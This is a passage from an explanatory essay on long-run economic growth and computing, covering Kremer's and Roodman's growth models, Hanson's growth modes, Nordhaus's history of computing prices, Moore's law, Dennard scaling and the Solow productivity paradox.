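A is the level of technology and A' is the amount it gains per year. L is the number of people looking for ideas, and g is a constant that reflects how productive they are. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much more they discover when there are more of them. It is below one if they duplicate each other's work, and above one if they learn enough from each other to outweigh the duplication. The exponent φ (phi) measures how existing knowledge affects the search. It is positive if old ideas help people find new ones, and negative if people have already found the easy ideas and the rest are harder.

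Dividing by A gives the growth rate of technology:

A'/A = g·L^λ / A^(1−φ)

Suppose φ is below one and the number of people looking for ideas grows at a steady rate n. The top of the fraction then grows at λn, while the bottom grows at (1 − φ) times the growth rate of technology. The growth rate can hold steady only if top and bottom grow equally fast, so in the long run:

growth rate of technology = λn/(1 − φ)

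Kremer set technology growth at 2 percent and population growth at 1 percent, then looked for values of λ and φ that would also reproduce the acceleration of earlier millennia. He got a λ of 1.2 and a φ of 0.4, which give technology growth of 1.2 × 1 percent / (1 − 0.4) = 2 percent. One equation can therefore fit both periods, but he chose the values to make it fit and did not measure them separately.

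The same research equation therefore produces runaway growth when population follows output, and steady growth when population grows at a rate independent of output. It also implies that long-run growth depends on a rising number of researchers. If n halves, long-run growth halves too. If n falls to zero, people still find ideas, but each year's ideas add a smaller percentage to the stock, and growth falls toward zero.

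American history fits this account poorly. As Roodman points out, US population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, while growth in income per person held steady. Part of the explanation is that n counts people looking for ideas anywhere in the world. Their number can grow faster than the population while the share of people working in research rises, and it has had to grow faster because measured research productivity has fallen. But that share can't rise forever, so on this view growth could slow from 2 percent unless something such as AI makes up for the shortage of researchers.

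### Roodman's random histories

The standard growth models of the 1950s produce steady growth because they assume that technology and labour grow at fixed rates that nothing in the economy can alter. When Roodman let output feed back into every input, steady growth disappeared and the model economy almost always exploded or decayed.

His explanation for Open Philanthropy's readers uses an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, education and technology, producing one unit of output. Over a generation, people invest enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and education doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so each input gains four units instead of one and rises from two to six. Output rises ninefold, to 36, compared with fourfold in the first generation, although people invested the same share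 of their income in both.

In this account, a society with few children can still accelerate its growth by spending its rising output on research. This depends on whether research spending can substitute for population growth. In Kremer's model it can't, because only people have ideas.

To estimate the strength of the feedback, Roodman added chance to the accelerating equation. Growth at each moment is the sum of the feedback term, a constant drift and a random shock, which might represent a plague or an early discovery of the wheel. Each shock affects all later growth by changing the size of the economy, so the model describes a range of possible histories. Roodman looked for the values that made the actual history since 10,000 BC most probable, and estimated b at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. In simulations starting from output in 2019, half the futures reach infinite output by 2047,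 and the chance of never reaching it is about one in 10^69.

Errors in the ancient figures have a fairly small effect on the central date. When he shrank or enlarged the early estimates by as much as a factor of 2.7, the date moved only to 2050 or 2043. Extending the data back a million years and using annual figures after 1950 moved it to 2060. But when he fitted the same equation to population alone, the date was 2175, because that series includes the fall in fertility.

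Roodman's model errs in the same direction for several dates in a row, when its errors should be random. Fitted to the data up to 1700, it gives only about a 5 percent chance of output as high as the world reached in 1820, and growth up to 1870 and 1913 was again faster than the model predicted. From 1960 onwards, output falls increasingly short of the model's predictions. The model smooths over both the Industrial Revolution and the steady growth that followed, the two developments a forecaster would most want it to explain.

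The model implies faster growth than the world has recently had. According to its formula for the waiting time, with a b of 0.55 and no random shocks, output would need a starting growth rate of about 6.5 percent a year to reach infinity in the 28 years from 2019 to 2047. World output had been growing at little more than half that rate. The model infers the growth rate from the size of the economy and gives no special weight to recent growth.

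Roodman's model does even worse with income per person. He used France to represent the frontier because its records go back unusually far, and the typical simulated history exploded before 6600 BC. The model fits total output well largely because, for a long period, growth in output meant growth in population.

Roodman doesn't expect infinite output either. He reads the result as a sign that the human economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, and the instability could push output up or down. In one simulation he added natural resources that production uses up and that renew slowly. The economy took off as before, then exhausted the resources, and output fell to zero.

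### Continuous acceleration or a few jumps

A series of separate jumps could also produce falling doubling times. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, modelled the past two million years as several economies growing side by side, each at its own constant rate. The fastest starts out too small to notice but eventually outweighs the others, and from then on the whole economy grows at its pace. One version of the model added the economies together, while the version Hanson preferred also let them help or displace one another, so that some transitions were gradual.

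| Phase | Doubling time, simple sum | Doubling time, preferred version |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Between farming and industry | 58 years | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

Both versions fit the data with an average error under 2 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best single accelerating curve. A closer fit is expected, since each version has eight adjustable numbers and the single curve has two or three. The 58-year phase has no obvious historical meaning. It seems to be there because a simple sum can't reproduce a slow transition without it.

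Hanson's forecast of an economy that doubles every couple of weeks assumes that the next phase will speed up growth by about as much as earlier ones did. Small changes in how a modeller represents the past transitions greatly alter the forecast. The preferred version gives doubling times between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks, while a simpler calculation gives anything from about 18 days to four years. The preferred version also implies that the next phase should have begun in 1976 or 1996, and that industry by itself grows by almost 12 percent a year, a rate the world economy has never approached.

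The data may not be good enough to decide which description fits better. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's estimates for the period between 10,000 BC and 400 BC to what appears to be a single speculative paragraph in a book by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, published decades earlier. Sources copy one another, so their agreement offers little reassurance. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) notes that Maddison relied heavily on the same book for his population estimates before 1500.

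Estimates of output are even weaker. For dates before 1500 that Maddison doesn't cover, Roodman assumed that income per person moved in step with population. His series therefore shows average income falling from $551 to $541 between 1300 and 1400, a century in which the Black Death raised English wages steeply. He acknowledges that the assumption may understate such effects.

Even at face value, the early figures show no smooth acceleration. In Kremer's table, population grew by 0.14 percent a year between 1000 and 500 BC, a pace it didn't reach again until after AD 1000. Garfinkel fitted the accelerating equation to population estimates from 10,000 BC to 1700 and found that b could lie anywhere between about −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes zero, which would mean plain exponential growth. He thinks a single change around the Industrial Revolution explains the evidence at least as well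 as a long acceleration. The sources of growth also changed. Early growth came mostly from farmers clearing land, spreading crops and acquiring draught animals, and organised research contributed almost nothing.

In the discussion of Garfinkel's essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano defended the view that growth accelerated continuously. He argued that if output grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have produced a 13,000-fold rise. The estimates show a rise of about 50-fold over that earlier period, so growth must have sped up well before industrialization. But Christiano conceded that this depends on the figure for AD 1. If the true figure was higher, and output only doubled between then and 1500, the same calculation gives a rise of about 100-fold over the earlier period. Given the quality of the estimates, that is too close to 50-fold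 to show any acceleration.

He put more weight on the centuries after 1500, for which the evidence is better. Growth rose over several centuries, which is a poor fit for a model that jumps from one constant rate to another. Random shocks to a smoothly accelerating economy would also produce bursts that look like revolutions in hindsight. Garfinkel replied that a change from farming to industry could easily take centuries, and that potatoes and maize from the Americas gave population a one-time boost after 1500. The English productivity estimates for the years before 1600 are too imprecise to settle the matter.

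Roodman objected that Garfinkel should have tested whether b is above zero, not whether it equals one. Kremer's proportional growth requires b to equal one, but an economy with any b above zero still accelerates towards infinity. This is mathematically correct, though Garfinkel's range for the years before 1700 includes zero. Roodman accepted that growth may have come in episodes, and gave significant weight to the possibility that all of them are in the past. But he disputed that episodes make another explosion less likely, since Hanson had started from episodes and forecast the fastest growth of anyone.

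## 1940 to 2004: the exponential growth of computing

Computing clearly jumped from one growth rate to another, whereas economists disagree about whether the world economy ever did. Before the Second World War, the cost of a calculation fell slowly. For sixty years from the 1940s, the amount of calculation a dollar could buy grew by more than half each year on average.

### The price of a calculation since 1850

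*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) compares 253 ways of calculating, from pencil and paper to personal computers. One unit of computing power is the speed of a person who, working by hand, adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds.

The comparison is difficult because the tasks changed. Most early machines could only add, so Nordhaus judges them by how fast they added. For machines that could also multiply and store numbers, he uses formulas that combine several features. One comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec:

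power = [6 + log₂(memory) + ½ × word length] / [(7 × time to add + time to multiply) / 8]

Memory and word length (the size of the numbers the machine handles) are measured in bits, and times in seconds. The denominator is the average time per operation, assuming seven additions for every multiplication. For the clerk it is 129/8, or about 16 seconds. If the clerk holds one digit in mind (3.3 bits) and works with five-digit numbers (16.6 bits), the numerator is also about 16, so the clerk's power is one.

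Nordhaus measures recent computers with benchmarks, which are standard sets of programs such as word processing, chess and crash simulation. Errors could build up as he links one measure to the next, so a colleague checked the result by timing a Dell computer on a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. The computer was 470 billion times as powerful as a clerk by this direct test, compared with 410 billion times by the linked index.

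To find the price of a calculation, Nordhaus estimates the hourly cost of using each machine. He assumes that interest costs 10 percent of the purchase price each year, that wear and obsolescence cost another 10 percent, and that the machine runs for 2,000 hours a year. A $1,000 computer therefore costs $200 a year, or 10 cents an hour, plus operating costs.

According to his abstract, computing has improved on hand calculation by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the measure. His detailed results for 1850 to 2006 show that speed rose by a factor of about 2 trillion, computing per inflation-adjusted dollar by about 7 trillion, and computing per hour of wages by about 73 trillion. The last figure is the largest because wages rose about tenfold.

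Very little of this growth came before the Second World War. In a 1909 test by the manufacturer Burroughs, a clerk with an adding machine was six times as fast as one without. The typical machine of 1900 to 1939 provided about five times as much computing per dollar as hand calculation. As late as 1946, a Japanese abacus champion won four of five contests against the US Army's best calculator operator in Japan.

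Nordhaus reports logarithmic growth rates, which are lower than ordinary ones when growth is fast. His average of 45 percent a year since 1945 is 57 percent in ordinary terms, or a doubling every 18 or 19 months. The table converts his estimates for each period.

| Period | Growth in computing per dollar, per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6 percent | over 100 years |
| 1945–1955 | 57 percent | 1.5 years |
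| 1955–1965 | 53 percent | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 44 percent | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 24 percent | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 110 percent | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 84 percent | 1.1 years |

The most likely date for the break is 1944, although the data can't separate it from neighbouring years. Estimates for machines built before 1945 differ by up to a factor of three, which makes the pre-war growth rate uncertain but hardly affects a gain of several trillionfold. The rate also varied considerably after the war, and Nordhaus could not explain the slower growth in the middle of that period.

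Official US price indexes for computers fall much more slowly than his series, partly because a computer does more than calculate. In late 2005 a Dell desktop cost $809, including $218 for the processor. The rest paid for the disk drives, software, case and assembly, whose prices were probably falling more slowly.

### Fast growth before the microchip

The break came about 15 years before the first integrated circuits, which put several components on one piece of silicon. Mechanical calculators were slow because they had to turn wheels, and the typical machine before 1940 completed less than one cycle a second. Engineers replaced the wheels first with relays, switches that an electromagnet opens and closes, and then with vacuum tubes, which switch a current without moving parts. The typical machine ran at 25,000 cycles a second in the 1940s and 180,000 in the 1950s. From 1945 engineers also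 worked out how to store a program inside the machine, so it could go from one step to the next without an operator's intervention.

Transistors began to replace tubes in computers in the mid-1950s. They did the same job but were smaller and used less power. On Nordhaus's estimates, computing per dollar grew about 6,000-fold between 1945 and 1965. Almost none of that growth relied on integrated circuits, so Moore's law can't explain the first twenty years of the trend.

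Growth may have lasted so long because engineers moved to a new technology whenever the old one approached its limits. No relay could have switched as fast as a tube, so a forecast based on relays alone would have shown growth levelling off. This explanation fits the years up to about 1971, when Intel introduced the microprocessor, a whole processor on one chip. After that, the gains came from refining one basic technology, and they were fastest between 1985 and 1995.

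### What Moore predicted

Gordon Moore was head of research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor when he made his forecast, and his argument was about cost. Moore (1965) explained in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* that a simple chip costs about the same to make however many components it holds, so adding more makes each one cheaper. But a single flaw can ruin the whole chip, and a chip with more components is more likely to have one. The cost per component is therefore lowest at an intermediate number of components.

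Suppose a chip costs $10 to make, each component has a 1 percent chance of failing, and one failure ruins the chip. With 10 components on the chip, each working component costs $1.11 on average. With 100 it costs 27 cents, and with 500 it costs $3.04, because almost every chip is useless. If engineers halve the failure rate, the number of components that gives the lowest cost per component doubles from about 100 to about 200, and that cost falls to 14 cents.

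In 1965 the cost per component was lowest on chips with 50 components, a number that had been doubling roughly every year. Moore expected the rate to stay nearly constant for at least ten years, with the number reaching about 1,000 in 1970, at a tenth of the 1965 cost per component, and 65,000 in 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he drew his trend line through only five points, for chips developed between 1959 and 1964.

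Moore did not forecast how fast computers would become or predict that the doubling would go on indefinitely. He credited the name "Moore's law" to Carver Mead, an engineer at the California Institute of Technology, who began using it in the mid-1970s.

Ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, calculated that the number of components on the most complex chips had grown about 65,000-fold since 1959, and broke that growth down by cause (Moore, 1975, *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*). Chips had become 20 times larger in area, and finer lines fitted 32 times as many components into the same area. He attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "device and circuit cleverness", such as wasting less space between components.

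Moore thought cleverer design could contribute at most another factor of four, because the latest memory chips had little empty space left. So he predicted that growth would slow to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade. A 65,000-fold rise is 16 doublings, and larger chips and finer lines account for a little over nine of them. Nine doublings in 16 years is one every 21 months, which is close to his prediction.

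Writers often give the doubling time as 18 months. Nordhaus attributes this figure to Moore, but Moore's 1975 paper gives two years. Mollick (2006) asked authors where the 18 months came from, and none could trace it. Others credit David House, Moore's colleague at Intel, but he was talking about the speed of chips rather than the number of components.

The two-year figure held up well. In 2006 the main processor of Sony's PlayStation 3 had 234 million transistors, according to the Computer History Museum's *1974*. Reaching that number from the 50 components of 1965 took about 22 doublings in 41 years, or one every 22 months.

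### How smaller transistors became faster

A transistor is a switch in which the voltage on one part, the gate, turns a current on or off. If engineers bring the two ends of the switch closer together and change nothing else, the gate starts to lose control of the current. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out how to avoid this. In their method, engineers divide every dimension and the voltage by the same number, κ (kappa), and multiply the concentration of the impurities they add to the silicon by κ. The electric field inside the transistor is voltage divided by distance, so it stays the same and the smaller switch behaves like the larger one.

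This procedure, known as Dennard scaling, has three useful results:

- **Heat.** Current also falls by a factor of κ. Power is voltage times current, so each transistor uses κ² times less. It also takes up κ² times less area, which means that a square millimetre of chip gives off as much heat as before.
- **Speed.** To switch, a transistor has to move a certain amount of charge. That charge falls by κ² while the current falls only by κ, so switching takes κ times less time.
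- **Cost.** If a finished slice of silicon costs about the same to process, each transistor on it costs about κ² times less.

To double the number of transistors on a chip of the same size, κ has to be the square root of two, about 1.41. The following figures are for an imaginary chip.

| | Old chip | New chip |
|---|---|---|
| Line width | 1 micrometre | 0.71 micrometres |
| Transistors | 1 million | 2 million |
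| Voltage | 5 volts | 3.5 volts |
| Cycles per second | 50 million | 71 million |
| Power per transistor | 10 microwatts | 5 microwatts |
| Power of the whole chip | 10 watts | 10 watts |

The new chip has twice as many transistors and each can switch 1.41 times as often, so it can do up to 2.8 times as much work with the same electrical power. If a new generation arrives every two years, the number of transistors grows by 41 percent a year, but the maximum work a chip can do grows by 68 percent a year. This is one reason computing power rose faster than Moore's transistor counts.

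Dennard and colleagues tested the rule by building transistors at two scales, with κ equal to five. When they shrank the axes for voltage and current by the same factor, the measurements for the small transistors closely matched those for the large ones.

They also found two things that do not scale. A thinner wire has more resistance, so signals take as long as before to cross it, even though the transistors at either end have become faster. A transistor also never switches off completely. The voltage needed to reduce its current by a given factor doesn't shrink with the transistor, so leakage gets worse as voltages fall. Leakage was a minor problem in 1974, but it had largely ended this kind of scaling by about 2004.

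Dennard scaling explains only part of the rise in clock speed, the number of cycles a chip completes per second. Personal computers went from about 5 million cycles per second in 1981 to about 2 billion around 2000, a 400-fold increase. Nineteen years of scaling, at one generation every two years, would have produced about a 27-fold increase. Designers achieved much of the rest by splitting each instruction into shorter steps and letting chips run hotter than the scaling rule required.

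### Why the pace was so regular

The laws of physics allowed transistors to shrink but didn't determine how quickly. The cost of a new chip factory doubled about every four years. If the price of a chip stays the same, its maker has to sell about twice as many to pay for a factory that costs twice as much. Chipmakers could sell that many because people kept finding new uses for cheaper components, first in large computers and later in personal computers and phones.

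Memory chips were especially important. They consist of one simple cell repeated many times, so they are easy to design and well suited to testing finer circuit lines. According to Mollick, chipmakers could rarely meet the demand for each new generation.

Competition from Japan then made delay costly. In 1976 the Japanese government and five electronics companies began a joint research programme to catch up with American chipmakers, and by 1983 Japanese firms had three quarters of the world market for memory chips. The decisive generation of chips stored about 64,000 bits each. Most American firms ran into trouble when they tried to include techniques meant for the next generation, while Japanese firms improved their existing designs and reached the market almost two years earlier.

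Mollick argues that before there were foreign rivals, slow development would have made the whole generation late. Once there were rivals, a firm lost customers if it was slow or if it attempted too much at once, and these two risks pushed companies towards the same schedule.

From the early 1990s, the American chip industry wrote the schedule into national roadmaps, which listed the line widths, materials and equipment chipmakers would need years later. To move to finer lines, a chipmaker needs new lenses, chemicals and testing machines from dozens of suppliers, and each supplier will invest only if it expects the others to be ready too. The roadmaps helped suppliers coordinate by giving them all the same target dates.

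### Law, target or learning curve

By then Moore's law had become a target that helped to bring about its own success, but Moore told Mollick that in 1975 he didn't think anybody was planning their business around the forecast. The target also can't explain the twenty years of rapid growth before Moore published his forecast. And ambition alone is not enough, since carmakers would have doubled fuel economy every two years if they had known how. The roadmaps worked because engineers already knew from Dennard scaling how they could meet the targets.

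Moore's law also looks more exact than it was because its meaning shifted. Moore first counted components on the chip with the lowest cost per component, then on the most complex chips. His 1975 graph has no points for 1965 to 1968, when no product came close to the possible maximum. Later writers used memory chips, then processor speed. Mollick plotted the density of 43 memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s and found that it doubled about every 26 months.

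Another possibility is that costs fall because manufacturers learn from experience. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell as a factory built more of them. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* notes that he studied a fixed design, so his original finding did not cover new inventions. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) contrasts this with Moore's law, which relates improvement to time. Economists now apply Wright's law to technologies in general:

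cost = a × (total number ever produced)^(−b)

Here a is a constant and b measures how quickly costs fall with experience. If b is 0.32, each doubling of total production cuts the cost by 20 percent.

If costs fall with time, as in Moore's law, a buyer can simply wait for them to drop. If they fall as total production grows, as in Wright's law, a slump in demand slows progress and a surge speeds it up. But if total production doubles every year and each doubling cuts costs by 20 percent, Wright's law predicts the same 20 percent annual decline as a version of Moore's law would. Chip production grew roughly exponentially for decades, so we can't determine which law is right from the history of chips alone.

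*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six proposed laws using data on 62 technologies. It forecast later costs using only the information available at earlier dates, then checked the forecasts against actual costs. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but by a small margin, and a later paper co-written by Farmer describes Wright's and Moore's laws as roughly tied. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and the two laws' forecasts usually erred in the same direction by similar amounts. Neither result shows that production causes costs to fall, because falling costs also lead people to buy more.

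*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) treats each year's change in cost as a steady trend plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so forecasts become less reliable over longer periods. For transistors, the paper's simplest formula implies that cost falls about 150-fold over ten years, with a typical error of a factor of 2.4 either way. That error gives a range of about 60-fold to 360-fold, which is still very informative.

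### How unusual computing is

Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies. Costs fell by a statistically significant amount in 53 of them. In only five did costs fall by more than about 11 percent a year, and four of those were computer hardware or related electronics.

| Technology | Average fall in cost per year |
|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 57 percent |
| Hard disks | 44 percent |
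| Transistors | 39 percent |
| Memory chips | 36 percent |
| Laser diodes | 30 percent |
| Polyester fibre | 11 percent |
| Solar panels | 10 percent |
| Cars | 8 percent |
| Milk | 2 percent |

The records cover different periods, and the researchers used whatever data they could find, so the exact ranking means little. But the gap between the first five and the rest is too wide for these differences to explain. Nordhaus found that even the price of electricity, one of the most important technologies of the industrial age, fell by only 6 percent a year relative to wages in its first half-century, compared with 47 percent a year for computing after the war. Coal, which had freed the English economy from its dependence on land, cost about as much in 2013 as in 1890, after inflation.

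## 1973 to 2005: why cheap computing raised productivity so little

Between 1975 and 1995, the computing a dollar could buy grew faster than almost anything else in the economy. Over roughly the same years, American productivity grew half as fast as it had before. In July 1987, the economist Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review*, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists call this mismatch the Solow paradox.

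The figures below, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Average annual rate of change of productivity growth*, cover output per hour worked in US businesses outside farming.

| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1947–1973 | 2.8 percent | 25 years |
| 1973–1979 | 1.2 percent | 58 years |
| 1979–1990 | 1.4 percent | 50 years |
| 1990–1995 | 1.5 percent | 47 years |
| 1995–2000 | 2.5 percent | 28 years |
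| 2000–2005 | 3.0 percent | 23 years |
| 2005–2008 | 1.7 percent | 41 years |

Growth in income per person slowed less than growth in output per hour after 1973 because a growing share of Americans took paid work. Productivity growth also slowed in other rich countries. Maddison estimated that total factor productivity growth fell from 2.14 to 0.50 percent a year in Germany, from 1.79 to 0.61 in France and from 1.20 to 0.23 in Japan. Reed College's *Case of the Day*, which reproduces his figures, notes that the slowdown began around the time of the 1973 oil embargo. Computers probably did not cause such a widespread slowdown, but they did not offset it either.

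### Growth accounting

Economists estimate how much each input adds to growth with a method called growth accounting. It assumes that firms keep renting more of an input until the last dollar they spend on it brings in just one dollar. Suppose an economy produces $100 of output and pays $4 of it to the owners of computers. One percent more computing costs 4 cents, so it should bring in about 4 cents, which is 0.04 percent of output. An input's contribution to growth is therefore its share of income times its growth rate:

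growth of output = (computers' share × growth of computers) + (other capital's share × growth of other capital) + (labour's share × growth of hours worked) + TFP growth

If computers earn 4 percent of income and their quantity grows by 20 percent a year, they contribute 0.8 percentage points to annual output growth. If other capital earns 26 percent and grows by 3 percent, it also contributes about 0.8 points. Labour, with 70 percent of income and growth of 1 percent, contributes 0.7 points. If output grows by 3 percent, the remaining 0.7 points are total factor productivity (TFP) growth.

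*Computers and Output Growth Revisited* (Oliner and Sichel, 1994) estimated how much computer hardware contributed to economic growth. From 1970 to 1992, the quantity of computers in American businesses grew by 27.6 percent a year, about eight times as fast as other capital. But computers accounted for only 0.6 percent of income, so they contributed 0.16 percentage points of the 2.77 percent annual growth in output.

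Most firms owned their computers, so Oliner and Sichel had to estimate what renting them would have cost. They assumed that each dollar's worth of computers had to earn the same return as other capital, 12.3 percent a year, and also cover its loss in value, 24.3 percent a year. That comes to about 37 cents a year, compared with 15 cents for other equipment and buildings. But computers earned little in total because they made up only 2 percent of the value of business equipment and buildings.

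This method would understate the contribution of computers if they were unusually profitable, so Oliner and Sichel tried the most favourable estimates they could find. One study of 367 firms had put the return on computers at 81 percent a year, which raised the contribution for 1987 to 1991 to 0.35 points. Another had found that workers who used computers earned 10 to 15 percent more than others. Counting that premium raised the contribution for 1984 to 1989 from 0.21 to 0.38 points. Adding software and computer staff could roughly double the original estimate. All these figures are small compared with the fall in productivity growth of about 1.5 points. Oliner and Sichel replied to Solow that computers were not yet everywhere by the measure that matters for growth.

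The economist Dale Jorgenson estimated how much information technology (IT), meaning computers, software and communications equipment, contributed to TFP growth. By his estimate, IT's contribution rose from 0.06 percentage points a year in 1948–1973 to 0.19 in 1973–1990, while the contribution from everything else fell from 0.86 points to 0.06. Computers were already adding to growth when Solow wrote, but TFP growth from the rest of the economy had fallen by far more than IT's contribution had risen.

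### The revival after 1995

IT can raise output per hour in two ways. Firms that use it give their workers more and better equipment, and firms that make it learn to produce more computing from the same labour and materials. *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2013) estimated both effects.

| Percentage points per year | 1974–1995 | 1995–2004 | 2004–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
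| Using IT | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Making IT more efficiently | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Everything else | 0.79 | 1.56 | 0.92 |
| Growth of output per hour | 1.56 | 3.06 | 1.56 |

IT accounts for about half of the rise in productivity growth after 1995. Using earlier data, *Explaining a Productive Decade* (Oliner, Sichel and Stiroh, 2007) attributed a larger share to IT. It put the share at all of the increase between 1995 and 2000 and roughly two thirds of the increase over the years to 2006, although its published averages for each period imply about 57 percent. Jorgenson's estimates for TFP alone also attribute about half of the late-1990s increase to IT.

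Much of the surge came from cheaper chips. *U.S. Economic Growth in the Information Age*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that the price of memory chips fell 27,270-fold between 1974 and 1996 for the same performance, and that chip prices began to fall much faster in 1994 and 1995. Jorgenson attributed the faster decline to chipmakers starting to introduce a new generation every two years instead of every three. Oliner and colleagues add that chipmakers' profit margins narrowed. Growth accountants infer chipmaking efficiency from prices, so they can mistake a cut in margins for technical progress.

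The economist Robert Gordon doubted that computers explained productivity growth after 2000. Investment in IT fell sharply when the technology boom ended, and IT's contribution dropped from 1.84 to 1.12 percentage points a year on Oliner and colleagues' estimates, yet productivity growth rose again. Gordon thought it rose because firms had responded to falling profits by cutting staff and other costs. Data by industry support him. The industries whose profits fell most up to 2001 tended to have the largest productivity gains in the next few years, and IT investment was associated with faster productivity growth in the 1990s but not after 2000.

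Gordon later argued that the IT revolution had largely run its course after raising productivity growth for only about a decade. By 2012, growth had returned to its pre-1995 pace. *What Explains the Post-2004 U.S. Productivity Slowdown?* (2017) traces the slowdown to industries that make IT or use it heavily. Manufacturing, wholesale trade and retail trade accounted for 28 percent of hours worked but more than 80 percent of the slowdown. Byrne and colleagues accepted Gordon's account of the recent past but not his forecast. With chips still improving quickly in 2013, they saw a reasonable chance that productivity growth would return to its long-run average of 2¼ percent or exceed it.

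### Why computers' share of income stayed small

In Jones's plot of US data from 1985 to 2025, IT's share of output stays roughly between 3 and 4.5 percent. If that share had risen, rapid growth in computing would have had an increasing effect on the economy.

Falling prices largely offset the growth in quantity, as in Steindel's example of potato chips and computers. Byrne and colleagues estimate that the price of computer hardware fell more than a thousandfold relative to other prices between 1974 and 2012. Hardware's share of business income averaged 1.0 percent before 1995 and 1.1 percent after 2004.

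People write software, and its relative price fell by only 2 to 6 percent a year, compared with 15 to 23 percent for hardware. Software's share of business income rose from 1.0 to 3.8 percent. This resembles Baumol's effect, in which sectors that improve slowly take a growing share of spending.

Suppose 100 workers make gadgets and cut hair, and people want one haircut with every gadget. At first each worker can make one gadget or give one haircut a day, so 50 people work in each trade and produce 50 pairs. Then gadget makers become ten times as productive. If nobody changed trades, there would be 500 gadgets but only 50 haircuts, so most gadget makers become barbers. About nine workers now make gadgets and 91 cut hair, producing 91 pairs, which is 82 percent more than before. Because wages are the same in both trades, haircuts now account for 91 percent of spending instead of half. If gadget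 makers become ten times as productive again, output rises by only another 9 percent.

Real buyers are more flexible than this. Computers' share of income has not shrunk towards zero like the gadget makers' share, as it would have if computers had only done their old tasks more cheaply. In slides for the Hoover Institution (2025), Jones described a model by Benjamin Jones and Liu in which the share can stay steady because machines take over new tasks at about the same rate as they become cheaper at existing ones. Computing did spread to new tasks, from payrolls and airline bookings to word processing, email and online shopping.

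### Diminishing returns to computation

The price people would pay for more computing fell partly because each extra calculation was worth less than the last. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) measured this in five fields by comparing how much computing people used with the results they got. Weather forecasters, for example, had almost a trillion times as much computing in 2017 as in 1956. Their average error in three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017.

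| Field | Growth in computing used, per year | Gain from ten times as much computing |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 38 percent | 242 rating points |
| Go | 95 percent | 246 rating points |
| Weather, three days ahead | about 50 percent | a third of a degree Fahrenheit |
| Protein folding | 145 percent | 6.7 points out of 100 |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 70 percent | 43 percentage points more successful wells |

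In each field, exponential growth in computing produced roughly linear gains:

performance = a + b × log₁₀(computing)

Here a is a constant and b is the gain from ten times as much computing. If computing doubles every two years, it grows tenfold in about 6.6 years, so a chess program gains about 36 points a year from the extra computing. This yearly gain stays the same, although the amount of computing added gets larger every year.

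The reason is easiest to see in chess, where a program looks ahead by checking possible sequences of moves. If each player has ten possible moves at every turn, looking four moves ahead means checking 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means checking a million. Weather models divide the atmosphere into blocks, and halving the length, width and height of each block takes eight times as much computation.

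Thompson and colleagues found that one percent more computing improved performance by 0.02 to 0.11 percent, depending on the field. In chess and Go the figure was 0.05 percent, so 100 million times as much computing raises a program's rating only 2.5-fold. Ordinary capital has a several times stronger effect on GDP, which rises by 0.25 to 0.4 percent for each extra percent of capital.

These results, like any measure of capability, depend on the scale used. In chess, a lead of 400 rating points means odds of ten to one. Gaining 242 points therefore multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by four, so linear growth in ratings is exponential growth in the odds of winning. A drilling success rate can't exceed 100 percent, so BP's gain can't continue for long. BP also needed more computing because the easier sites were running out. With computing held constant, its success rate fell by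 14 percentage points a year, more than the roughly 10 points it gained each year from adding computing at its usual pace.

The effects of faster machines are also hard to separate from those of better programs. Differences in computing account for 88 percent of the variation in chess ratings in the data. Yet a modern program running on a 1994 personal computer would have played as well as Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer that examined 200 million positions a second. Because programs and computers improved at the same time, the method attributes some of the gains from better programs to computing. Some of the data are also sparse. Only five protein-folding systems had usable figures, and only one of four oil companies, BP, had good enough records.

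Growth accounting already allows for diminishing returns, because the price firms pay for computing reflects what the last unit is worth to them. Diminishing returns therefore help explain why computing's share of income stayed small. Adding them as a separate cause of slow growth would count the same effect twice.

### Errors in the statistics

Official statistics may also miss some of what computers produce, because many computers are in banks, hospitals and offices, where output is hard to measure. When a bank installs a cash machine, its customers can withdraw money at night, but a count of transactions may not show any improvement. *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1999) reviews mismeasurement as one of the common explanations.

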